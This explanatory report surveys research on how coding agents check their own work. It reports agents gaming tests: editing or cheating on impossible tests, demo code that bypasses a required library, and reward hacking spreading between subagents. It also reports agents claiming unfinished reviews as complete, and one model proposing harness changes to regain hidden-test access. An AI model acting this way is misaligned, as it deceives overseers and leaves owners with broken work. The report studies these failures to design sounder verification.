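*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) shows what agents' own tests miss over a long series of requests. Cuadron and Gupta built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation, but the agent works on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests grade the agent's work on every request, and the agent never learns the result. Ten agents finished an average of 51% of the chains with every hidden test passing.

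One chain comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was to add three decorators, labels that a programmer puts above a function to register it as a command. Two of the three also had to work when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol did this correctly. Request 9 was to let programmers combine all three on one function. In a new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators came from the latest commit, concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve", and redesigned them. It tested the combined form and ran the 41 visible tests for this part of the library, which all passed. The hidden test for request 9 also passed, but two from request 8 failed because a decorator used alone no longer registered anything.

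In another chain, the outdated tests were already in the project. Earlier requests had removed a colon from the output of the lkml library, but two visible tests still expected it. Claude Fable 5 saw them fail while working on an unrelated request, and rightly checked that they had also failed before its change. It then put the colon back "so all tests pass" and broke two hidden tests from the earlier requests.

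In 38.5% of the first mistakes in a chain, the agent's work passed every hidden test for the new request and broke only earlier behavior. If the main agent tests only what each subagent was asked to add, it will accept this kind of work.

### FeatureArc: building on unchecked work

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 features in stages. The features come from 53 open-source projects in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. The researchers recovered 263 stages from the projects' histories, with 2 to 10 per feature. In one example, the first stage adds a command that starts a run, the second adds one that also waits for the run to finish, and the third lets runs accept files. The stages are much larger than a typical SWE-bench fix. The developers' median change was 426 lines of source code.

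The agent receives one specification at a time, with acceptance criteria and the exact names and error messages to use. It keeps the same conversation and code throughout and can test its work however it likes. Hidden tests grade each stage, and a final set checks the whole feature. The agent is not told the results, and nobody repairs a failed stage before the next one begins.

| Agent | First stage passed | Whole feature passed | Stages passing hidden tests | Stages ending with a passing self-test | Of those, passing hidden tests |
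|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% | 55.5% | 81.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 23.3% | 49.4% | 97.3% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 17.8% | 40.3% | 62.4% | 41.5% |
| All ten | 62.7% | 28.5% | 50.4% | 73.8% | 52.7% |

The last three columns count only the hidden tests of new behavior. Gemini 3.8 Flash ended nearly every stage with a passing self-test, and about half of those stages were wrong.

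In most runs, the agent failed one of the first two stages and never recovered (36.2% at the first stage and another 20.7% at the second). Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature. Agents completed 44.4% of the two-stage features but only 1.5% of those with five or more stages.

Agents passed the hidden tests of the next stage's new behavior 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% of the time after failing one. Because some features are harder than others, Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, but the gap hardly shrank (72.6% against 29.0%). This comparison doesn't account for differences in ability between agents. Cuadron and Gupta avoided that problem by also giving the same agents the same requests on the developers' correct code. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often on that code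 than on code with an undetected mistake.

Cuadron and Gupta also separated the effect of undetected mistakes from the effect of who wrote the code. When an agent's earlier code had passed the hidden tests, its success rate on the next request was within four points of its rate on human code. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from undetected mistakes, so a main agent has reason to check the price cache before asking another subagent to build on it.

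FeatureArc's agents rarely caught such mistakes. Three models read the transcripts and judged, by majority vote, that 72.9% of failed later stages involved an error left over from an earlier stage. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. One author labeled a sample without seeing the models' labels and agreed with them in 56 of 60 cases on whether the agent had noticed the error.

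Breaking earlier behavior was less of a problem here than in BOBA. Among runs in which every stage had passed the tests of its new behavior, 7.3% failed the corresponding tests for the whole feature. The two results are compatible because, although BOBA's agents broke earlier behavior in roughly 2.5% of requests, their chains were 20 requests long and they started each request with no memory of the last.

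### Why the final self-test was such a poor gate

Based on the published counts, a gate that accepted a FeatureArc stage whenever the agent's last test run passed would have a false acceptance rate of about 70% and a false rejection rate of about 23%.

Failed self-tests did not help much either. Agents ended 367 stages with a failing test, and in 321 of them they dismissed the failure as unrelated to their change or older than it. They confirmed this by running the test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321. Even that check can miss failures the agent caused, because from the second stage onward the starting code includes the agent's own earlier work.

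Testing every acceptance criterion helped but was often not enough. Agents did so in 68.4% of stages, and 54.9% of these passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% of stages where they tested only some criteria. Wang and colleagues examined 239 failed stages in which the agent had no earlier failure to contend with, had tested every criterion and had seen its tests pass. In 54.4% of them, the logic was wrong or the agent had misread the specification, and in 24.3% it had missed a case or left part of the work undone.

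An author examined the first failed expectation in 60 of these stages to check whether the hidden tests were too strict, as many in SWE-bench Pro are. In all 60, the agents had enough information to meet the expectation. A specification stated it outright in 34 cases, the specifications implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in 14.

An agent's own tests also don't detect when its code uses different names from those other code will use, because the tests use the same wrong names and pass. In 236 of the 1,304 stages that failed, the hidden tests did not compile, mostly because of missing or mismatched names and types. About three quarters of the missing names appeared in a specification the agent had received.

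### How much a passing self-test says

Yang and colleagues report what looks like a much better result in *Done, But Still Working*. They took 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B saw a self-test pass while working on SWE-bench Verified tasks, and sorted the first passing test by what the agent had run:

| What the agent ran | Share of runs | Patches passing the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The test file or module that holds the hidden tests | 52% | 72% |
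| Other tests from the project | 21% | 60% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 60% |
| Unclear | 22% | 70% |

Yet 72% is less impressive beside the base rate, the share of all work that passes. Qwen3.6-27B's final patches passed the hidden tests in 66–75% of runs, depending on the set of tasks. Averaged over all four rows, patches passed 68% of the time when the agent first saw a test pass. The same comparison gives similar results elsewhere:

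| Work | All of it passing hidden tests | Passing after a passing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureArc, all stages | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| FeatureArc, after a stage that passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| FeatureArc, after a stage that failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |
| BOBA, all requests | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| *Done, But Still Working* | 66–75% | 68% |

So the 24.5% in the third row is low mainly because few stages succeed after a failure, whatever the agent's tests show.

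The tasks also differ. Those in SWE-bench Verified are small fixes in mature projects, where existing tests cover the surrounding code. The hidden tests include pass-to-pass tests, many of them in the file the agent ran, so an agent that passes that file has already passed part of the grading suite. No existing tests cover the new behavior in FeatureArc, so agents have to write their own.

These differences are small partly because agents keep editing until their tests pass. BOBA's agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. By the end, an agent has fixed most of the faults its tests can detect, so most of the remaining faults are ones the tests miss. The final pass is therefore weak evidence that the work is correct, even if the tests helped along the way. Neither FeatureArc nor BOBA shows how well the same agents would have done without testing.

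What the agent tested is more informative than whether the test passed. In *Done, But Still Working*, running the right file rather than other tests was associated with a success rate 12 points higher. In FeatureArc, testing all criteria rather than some was also associated with a 12-point increase, comparing within the same stage. These are correlations, and an agent that picks the right tests may understand the task better. Some evidence suggests that an agent's own scripts deserve less trust than the project's tests. When Yang and colleagues stopped Qwen3.6-27B's runs at the first passing check and counted any script that ran without errors as a pass, its success rate fell by 8.7 points. When they used the project's tests instead, it fell by at most 3.9 points.

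Agents do not reliably do better work when they write more tests. Cuadron and Gupta compared 300 requests that agents had wrongly submitted as complete with 300 that they had completed correctly. The agents had written tests for 21.7% of the wrong ones and 10.0% of the correct ones, perhaps because they test more when a request is hard. In at least 43 of the wrong ones, the agent's output had named a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and the agent submitted anyway.

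### Requiring a test to fail first

The simplest remedy is to run self-tests on the old version first and require them, like fail-to-pass tests, to fail there and pass on the new version. For a bug fix, this exposes tests that assert nothing and tests that replace the faulty code with a mock.

For a new feature, a test can easily satisfy the rule by accident. Before anyone writes `apply_row`, every test that calls it fails, even one with no assertion. It is better to start with an empty `apply_row` that accepts its arguments and does nothing, because a test without an assertion then passes. The three tests above all fail against the empty function, as they should. But `test_blank` fails because the function leaves the price at 100, which is what the owner wanted for a blank cell. Failing first shows that a test is sensitive to the change, but not that its expected result is right.

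### Breaking the code to see whether the tests notice

Mutation testing, which SWE-ABS applied to SWE-bench's tests, works on self-tests too. For `apply_row`, five altered versions, or mutants, might be:

| Change to the code | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| A blank cell means 1 | `test_blank` |
| Reject a price of zero as well | `test_blank` |
| Never reject a price | `test_negative` |
| Never store the price | `test_number`, `test_blank` |
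| Reject only prices below −1 | none |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mutants detected}}{\text{mutants made} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

The score here is 4 out of 5. One mutant survived because no test tries a price such as −0.50, and adding one raises the score to 100%. The suite still requires blank cells to make products free, and two of the mutants are killed only because of that requirement. Mutation testing measures whether the tests detect changes in the code's behavior, so if that behavior is wrong, a higher score only means that the tests enforce it more strictly.

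Running a 30-second test suite against 200 mutants takes 100 minutes, and someone has to decide which surviving mutants are equivalent to the original program. Mutation testing is most useful where a missed fault would have serious consequences. It can also test the checks themselves. VerifierBench altered one condition at a time in each grading program and required at least one of its example solutions to get a different verdict.

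### Having another agent write the tests

To get a second reading of the request, which neither of these methods provides, the main agent can ask an agent that has not seen the code to write tests from the owner's words. If this agent assumes that blank cells leave prices unchanged, its test fails on the merged shop and reveals the disagreement. But a second copy of the same model may well make the same assumption as the main agent, and the owner's message doesn't mention blank cells. When two readings are possible, the main agent has to ask the owner.

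The larger difficulty is that tests written this way often reject good work. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from a specification alone. They ran the suites on the developers' correct code and, where the model had produced a wrong solution to the same request, on that too:

| Model | Suites accepting the correct code | Suites rejecting wrong code | Projects with wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
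| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |

Suites that did not run explain only part of this, since 76–89% of all suites ran. The figures for wrong code come from very few projects, so the ranking of the models means little. Taken at face value, Claude Fable 5's suites accepted wrong code more often than correct code. GLM-5.2's suites could be used to screen results, but they would reject much correct work. Out of 100 merged results, 60 of them correct, they would accept about 25 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, and send 35 correct ones back for more work. Such a suite may still help to rank several candidate patches, because the same unfair tests apply to all of them.

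VerifierBench, with 222 tasks and 4,993 example solutions, shows the same bias in complete checkers that agents wrote. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. On average, they accepted 79% of valid solutions for tasks that only required the right tool calls, 40% for software changes, and 28% for tasks where the checker had to judge an agent's interactions or the state they left behind.

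In the records of the nine models that the researchers analyzed, 88–96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task, good or bad. In one banking task, the agent had to submit a card application and record why a customer was closing an account. GPT-6 Astra's checker allowed only a fixed list of operations, which left out a harmless lookup that the task permits. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions because they used the lookup. GPT-6 Astra had tested the checker on an example without the lookup, but even that example failed because the model had already used up its budget for running code, and it submitted the checker anyway. Letting GPT-6 Astra reason for longer changed its overall score by at most about one point.

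A checker that has never accepted a complete solution is suspect, and one run on such a solution is enough to test whether it will. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two checkers for the same retail task, each in different agent software. For the first, the model carried out the requested exchange and used the resulting state as the standard, and the checker accepted all nine valid solutions. The second relied on an exchange that the model had never managed to carry out, and it accepted none of them. Both checkers rejected all eight invalid solutions, so testing them only on invalid solutions would not have revealed the difference.

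Confirming that the checker accepts one correct solution is still a weak test, because the checker may require details that the task leaves open. For the bulk update, the main agent could also upload the same prices with the products in a different order. This should leave the shop in the same state, so the checker should accept it too.

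## When the agent can see or change the check

An agent's own tests often repeat its mistakes, so a check that someone else wrote can reveal more. Cuadron and Gupta tested a minimal outside check on agents working through chains of 20 requests. Whenever an agent submitted wrong work, they told it only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. On average, the share of chains that ended with every hidden test passing rose from 51% to 59%. Depending on the model, agents repaired 28–60% of newly failing tests with the message and 8–30% without it. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. The repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which an agent broke a passing test.

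An agent that can run a check will also work toward passing it, which is not always the same as doing what the owner asked. Suppose the shop's test for stale prices opens a sample product page, uploads a spreadsheet and checks that the new price appears. A subagent could write separate price code for the sample page alone. The test is fair and would pass without tampering, but prices would still be stale on the ordinary product page that customers use. Tampering would mean changing the test so that it accepts the old price, or defeating it in some other way. Protecting the test file prevents that change, but it doesn't prevent the subagent from writing separate code for the sample page.

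### A library that passed its tests without being used

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied honest checks of this kind at Microsoft. Agents had to reproduce the behavior of the table component from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface parts, as a reusable library in the web framework Angular. The original is about 5,800 lines of code for React, another web framework. It served as the specification, so agents could look up any behavior they were unsure about. The instructions asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out one-piece demos.

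The researchers had 222 tests that operate tables in a web browser, for instance by clicking a column header and checking that the rows change order. A library only runs when a page uses it, so the tests run on a demo page that displays the tables. The React original passes all 222 tests.

Both agents ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each made three runs under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In one condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other two, it could run the tests any number of times and see their names and results, but not their code. The instructions in one of these two conditions included a warning to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal". The other condition left out this warning and some other guidance.

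Afterward, the researchers examined four parts of each table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. A part counted as bypassing the library if the demo itself contained the code that made the part work.

| Agent | Access to tests | Tests passed in each run | Parts bypassing the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
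| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, agents delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviors. They had checked their work with unit tests, which did not cover most of the interaction. One agent considered trying its library in a browser but decided the unit tests were enough.

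With access to the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those 11, some of the tested behavior did not use the library. This affected 20 parts. The library contained versions of 12 that the demo never called, and it lacked the other 8. One GPT-5.5 run put everything into a single 1,758-line file with no library, yet the agent listed reusable table components in its final message. The remaining run scored 161. Its agent never ran the tests and produced a library but no demo, much like the runs without access.

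Agents also left out work that the tests did not measure. In all three runs without the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 10 or 11 unit test files and the file needed to publish the library as a package. In its six runs with the tests, it wrote neither, even when the demo used the library throughout.

### Disabling code to see whether anything uses it

The score could not show which runs had bypassed the library, so Ma and colleagues traced the calls in the code and then confirmed the result with an experiment. Here is the column resizing from one GPT-5.5 run, simplified and translated into Python:

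```python
# In the library
class ColumnSizing:
    def set_width(self, column, width):
        self.widths[column] = max(self.minimum, width)

# In the demo, which never uses the class above
class DemoPage:
    def resize(self, column, change):
        width = self.widths[column] + change
        self.widths[column] = max(self.minimum, width)
```

The researchers changed the library's `set_width` to accept its arguments and do nothing, then reran the 29 resizing tests. All 29 still passed. They made the same change in a Claude Opus 4.7 run that had also scored 222, and 12 of the 29 tests failed because its demo relied on the library. Disabling each of the 12 unused parts left the results unchanged. As controls, the researchers disabled three parts that the demos used, and between 7 and 15 tests failed each time.

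When tests still pass with code disabled, they may not cover the behavior, or other code may be providing it. Removing the line that clears the shop's cache, as suggested earlier, checks for the first problem. In the table library, the resizing tests clearly worked, since they failed for Claude Opus 4.7, so GPT-5.5's demo had to contain a second copy of the resizing code. A main agent can tell the two cases apart by trying the feature while the code is disabled.

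Disabling a module and rerunning its tests is useful for checking merged work because subagents sometimes duplicate or overwrite each other's code. If the shop's bulk-update tests still pass after the main agent disables the bulk-update module, customers may be getting a different version from the one the subagent delivered. Each module requires one more test run. This method can find unused code, but it can't confirm that the code in use is complete.

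The study covers only one task, one agent program and two models that have since been superseded. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in five of its six runs with access to the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in two of six, both in runs without the warning. With so few runs, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The comparison with runs that had no tests is also uneven, because the researchers wrote the demos for those runs and made them use the library, so a demo with its own copy could not have appeared. The study shows that an agent can get a near-perfect score with the deliverable missing, but not how often this happens.

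### Cheating on checks, and how it spreads

An ordinary test suite can't measure cheating, because a pass may be genuine. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) therefore altered tests to contradict the written request and told agents to follow the request, so any pass was a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks made from SWE-bench Verified, but 2.9% of a similar set made from short programming problems. On another set of short problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% when the researchers told it to stop and report flawed tests.

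Ghosh's *Truthgate* (2026) tested newer models on short problems that no honest solution could pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%, but these rates don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary work. Adding one sentence that forbade the usual form of cheating cut Sonnet 5.5's cheats from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks, and its honest passes on ordinary tasks barely changed (28 of 30, down from 29). A main agent can easily add such a sentence to each subagent's instructions. It should also ask for a final report, since every agent that had cheated admitted it when asked for one, while Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never mentioned it otherwise.

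When an agent delegates work, cheating can spread because subagents read each other's code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them GPT-5.6 Luna. Each problem had one faulty test that a correct solution would fail, and the instructions forbade cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code that marked each submission as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

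Catching a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, a reviewer model rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheating code still cheated. The effect also carried over to new problems in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes (39% versus 32%).

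Models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often models start cheating on their own.

For merged work, Vaid recommends marking a submission as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Keeping rejected code off the branch that other subagents read also seems sensible, though the study did not test this. Choosing subagents by their visible scores is also risky. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that agents can receive more tasks because they cheat, and that cheats can survive when a system combines or selects candidate solutions.

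### Protecting the test files

A system can let agents read and run tests without letting them change the copy used to judge their work. Zhong and colleagues compared this read-only access with full access and with hidden tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also reduced honest success. Read-only access restored honest success and prevented edits to the tests, but some agents still cheated in other ways. Ghosh enforced the separation by copying the agent's work after the agent had stopped and running the tests on that copy, outside the agent's reach.

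*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested file protection on tasks that agents could solve honestly. The protection was part of a package that also included stricter grading and limits on which files agents could read. Across 13 models, mostly from 2025, the package cut the share of runs with cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed about the same (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Protected files therefore account for only part of the drop in cheating.

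When agents cannot edit the tests, they lose almost no feedback, but they can no longer correct a test that is wrong or out of date. If the owner decides that discounts should round down, the right change will fail a protected test that requires rounding up. Agents therefore need a way to report a bad test. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though the option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

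The protection has to cover everything that affects the verdict, including the software around the agent. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) cites an audit that found cheating could pass more than 15% of the tasks in five public benchmarks, and describes a setup that copies the tests in just before they run. In one search in *CoHARL* (2026), a model proposed six changes to the program that runs a coding agent, and an automatic gate rejected all six as attempts to restore access to hidden tests.

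### Holding tests back for the final decision

An agent that can see a test can aim to pass it, even if it can't change the test. A system can therefore show agents some tests while they work and save others for the final decision. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) shows 40–70% of the tests and holds back the rest, which include reworded requests and boundary cases.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests covered one feature at a time, and the held-back tests combined features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-back test might do both in one query.

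Nearly all agents scored close to perfect on the tests they could see. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-back ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. Failures like this were common, and they closely resemble interference between subtasks, even though one agent wrote the whole program. Deliberate cheating was rare. The largest gap between visible and held-back scores was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

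Choosing among candidates by visible score can make the problem worse. In one run, a search program chose a fake compiler that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-back ones over a real compiler that passed 53% and 43%. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports a similar problem when coding agents built other agents. Eleven runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-back ones.

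Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong, since most of the failures were not deliberate. Some of the gap may also exist because the held-back tests are harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026) warns about this and, where possible, subtracts the gap measured for a fixed reference design on the same two sets of tests. SpecBench's reference programs pass both sets, so its held-back tests are fair, but they could still be harder to satisfy.

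Holding back tests deprives the agent of information it might have used. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed for several other programs. The loss is greatest when the agent could fix a fault if it knew about it, as with the sqlparse library, where seeing some of the hidden tests helped with the rest.

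If the final tests fail, the system has to decide how much to reveal. Naming the failing test gives the most help, but that test is no longer held back. In production, TDAD moves failing hidden tests to the visible set, so someone has to keep writing new ones. Revealing only the verdict preserves the tests for longer, but each retry is another chance for wrong work to pass. If a wrong result passes with probability *a*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent wrong attempts passes is

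$$1-(1-a)^k$$

At the 30% false acceptance rate from the first section's example, three independent wrong attempts have a 66% chance of producing at least one false acceptance. Real attempts are not independent, because agents revise their earlier work, but a system should still limit the number of retries.

In the shop, the subagents can have the tests for their own parts. The test that exposes a stale price is a good one to hold back. If the main agent writes the code that connects the parts, it should not hold that test.

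### Using the deliverable as its user would

Hiding all 222 browser tests from the agent would not have guaranteed a usable table library, because the tests run on whatever demo the agent provides. The check has to test what the owner asked for. For a library, someone other than the agent has to write a separate program that installs it and builds tables with it.

Ma and colleagues did this for the six runs that had no access to the tests. Their programs were between 1,240 and 3,392 lines each, partly because every agent had chosen different names for its functions. Writing them also introduced errors. One program supplied keyboard navigation that the library lacked, and correcting that program lowered the score from 170 to 148. An owner can avoid much of this work by specifying the function names in advance, so that one program works with any solution.

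If the agent can run this program while it works, it loses no feedback. It may then aim to pass the program too, but it can't do so by putting the behavior only in its own demo. If the owner withholds the program, the agent may not learn until the end that nobody can install its library. The shop already has a user interface, so it needs no extra program. The gate only has to open the ordinary product page instead of a sample page that a subagent supplied.

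The owner can also look for shortcuts before the work starts. In Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet*, security engineers describe asking Codex how a lazy model might satisfy a goal, then having it tighten the criteria. For the table library, this step might have added a rule that the demo must take all its behavior from the library. This method takes no feedback away from the agent, but the engineers report it from experience and did not measure its effect.

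## Asking a model whether the goal is met

Asking a model whether a library is finished takes one sentence, while a program that tests the library from outside can run to thousands of lines. How far to trust the model's answer depends largely on what it has read, which can range from just the agent's own report to the whole project and a correct solution. The judges described here only read. A reviewer that can also run the program or receives test results has better evidence.

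### The agent's own report

A main agent that relies on its subagents' final messages uses the weakest evidence available. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often such messages claim work that the agent never did. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five long but feasible review jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, each with one to four planted defects. All the files fit in every tested model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so no agent had to skip any. A file counted as touched if the agent had seen even one line that appears in no other file.

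Twelve models made 1,140 runs, and 67.9% of those runs left at least one file untouched. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each final report with the list of touched files:

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

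So 80.4% of the incomplete reviews would have misled a reader. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, probably because many were reviewing the proofs, where defects were harder to find. But a main agent that reads such an admission knows that the work needs further review.

Delegation improved the agents' work more than their reporting of it. In a second experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade subagents. More reviews touched every file when agents had to delegate. When a review was still incomplete, the agents hid this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, and the Claude models did so more often than without subagents. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents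 to users without verifying them".

The researchers deliberately made these jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. Reports from ordinary work seem better, but not good enough to rely on. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, randomly sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 162 reports (37.2%), the agent made at least one claim that its own records contradicted or did not support.

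They also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In one case, a user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent changed a form component and the server code behind it, ran a build that passed, and reported "All changes are in place". But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and those still used plain text boxes. The build showed that the code compiled, but it would have passed whether or not the agent had changed those controls.

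### A judge that reads the transcript

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command that gives the decision to a second model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user types `/goal` followed by a condition of up to 4,000 characters, and the agent starts working. Each time the agent finishes a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. That model returns one of three verdicts, with a short reason:

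- "Not yet met" starts another turn, and the agent takes the reason as guidance.
- "Met" clears the goal and ends the loop.
- "Impossible" means that the condition can never hold. Claude Code then records the goal as failed.

The small model can't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the agent has already shown in the conversation. Anthropic's example of a workable condition is "All tests in test/auth pass". The agent runs the tests, the results appear in the conversation, and the model only has to read them, so an executable check in effect determines the answer. A condition such as "the code is good" produces no such result. The model would have to judge a program it has seen only in fragments, alongside the agent's favorable account of the work.

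The shop owner could write "`pytest tests/` exits 0 after the last edit, and the output lists `test_price_after_bulk_update` as passed." This rules out test results from before the final edit and runs that skipped the stale-price test. The model still has to detect, perhaps in a very long conversation, whether an edit followed the last test run. If a script can check the condition, Claude Code can run it at the same point instead of asking a model. Claude Code also postpones the evaluation while a subagent is still running, so that unfinished work isn't judged.

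A condition that is easy to confirm may not cover the whole goal. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a branch the pull request did not track, so the pull request had not changed. A condition that mentioned only the tests would still have been met.

Anthropic's documentation gives no error rates for this evaluator. The closest measurement comes from Yang and colleagues, who gave GPT-6 Astra work reports together with the records of the work. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they told it which kinds of false claims to look for, those figures rose to 87.0% and 90.9%. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only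 when the user pressed a button. The model noticed this only with the detailed instructions. Both sets of instructions asked the model to check whether the report was accurate, but an accurate report can still describe unfinished work.

### Summaries in place of a subagent's steps

When a system uses subagents, the judge often sees a transcript with gaps. It may show the task the main agent delegated and the answer it got back, but not the steps in between. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested how such gaps affect a judge. Seven models judged recorded runs from four benchmarks of general agent tasks, first with every step visible and then with some steps hidden behind a delegation. With steps hidden, the models gave a wrong verdict or none in 30.9% of the cases they had first judged correctly.

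The loss depended on how the researchers had told the models to judge:

| Instructions to the judge | Correct judgments lost |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict directly | 17.3% |
| Ask for hidden steps if necessary | 23.6% |
| Assess the visible evidence first | 34.0% |
| Assess the evidence, then audit the first verdict | 50.2% |

The direct judges look best largely because they almost always answered. A related experiment hid groups of small operations behind one larger action and counted wrong verdicts separately from missing ones. Direct judges switched to a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and gave none in 0.7%, while judges that audited their first verdict were wrong in 9.4% and gave none in 39.9%. For a completion gate, a missing verdict is safer than a wrong one because the system can respond by fetching the missing steps. Restoring the steps hidden by delegation recovered 86.9% of the lost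 judgments.

Some of the loss is ordinary inconsistency. The researchers counted only judgments that started out right, so random changes in a judge's answers could only add to the loss. In a smaller test with two of the models, asking again with the same steps hidden recovered 22.5–33.1% of the lost judgments. Showing which tools the hidden steps had used, but not what they returned, recovered 34.0–53.9%, and showing the full record recovered 73.6–82.5%. The judges in these benchmarks also answered different questions, such as whether a run was safe or which of two runs was better, so the 30.9% can't be used as an estimate for merged code. Still, to get a useful verdict on the shop, a main agent should pass on the subagents' actual test output along with their summaries.

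### A judge that reads the request and the code changes

A judge that reads the code changes does not depend on anyone's account of them, but it has to work out what the program will do. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this on 35 submissions to SWE-bench Verified that all used the same simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent, with different models and settings. Three models read 250 issues and 8,743 patches, with no access to the tests or the rest of the project, and judged whether each patch resolved its issue. Li then compared their verdicts with the test results.

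| Judge | Failed patches accepted (median) | Failed patches accepted (range across agents) | Successful patches accepted (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 77.8% |

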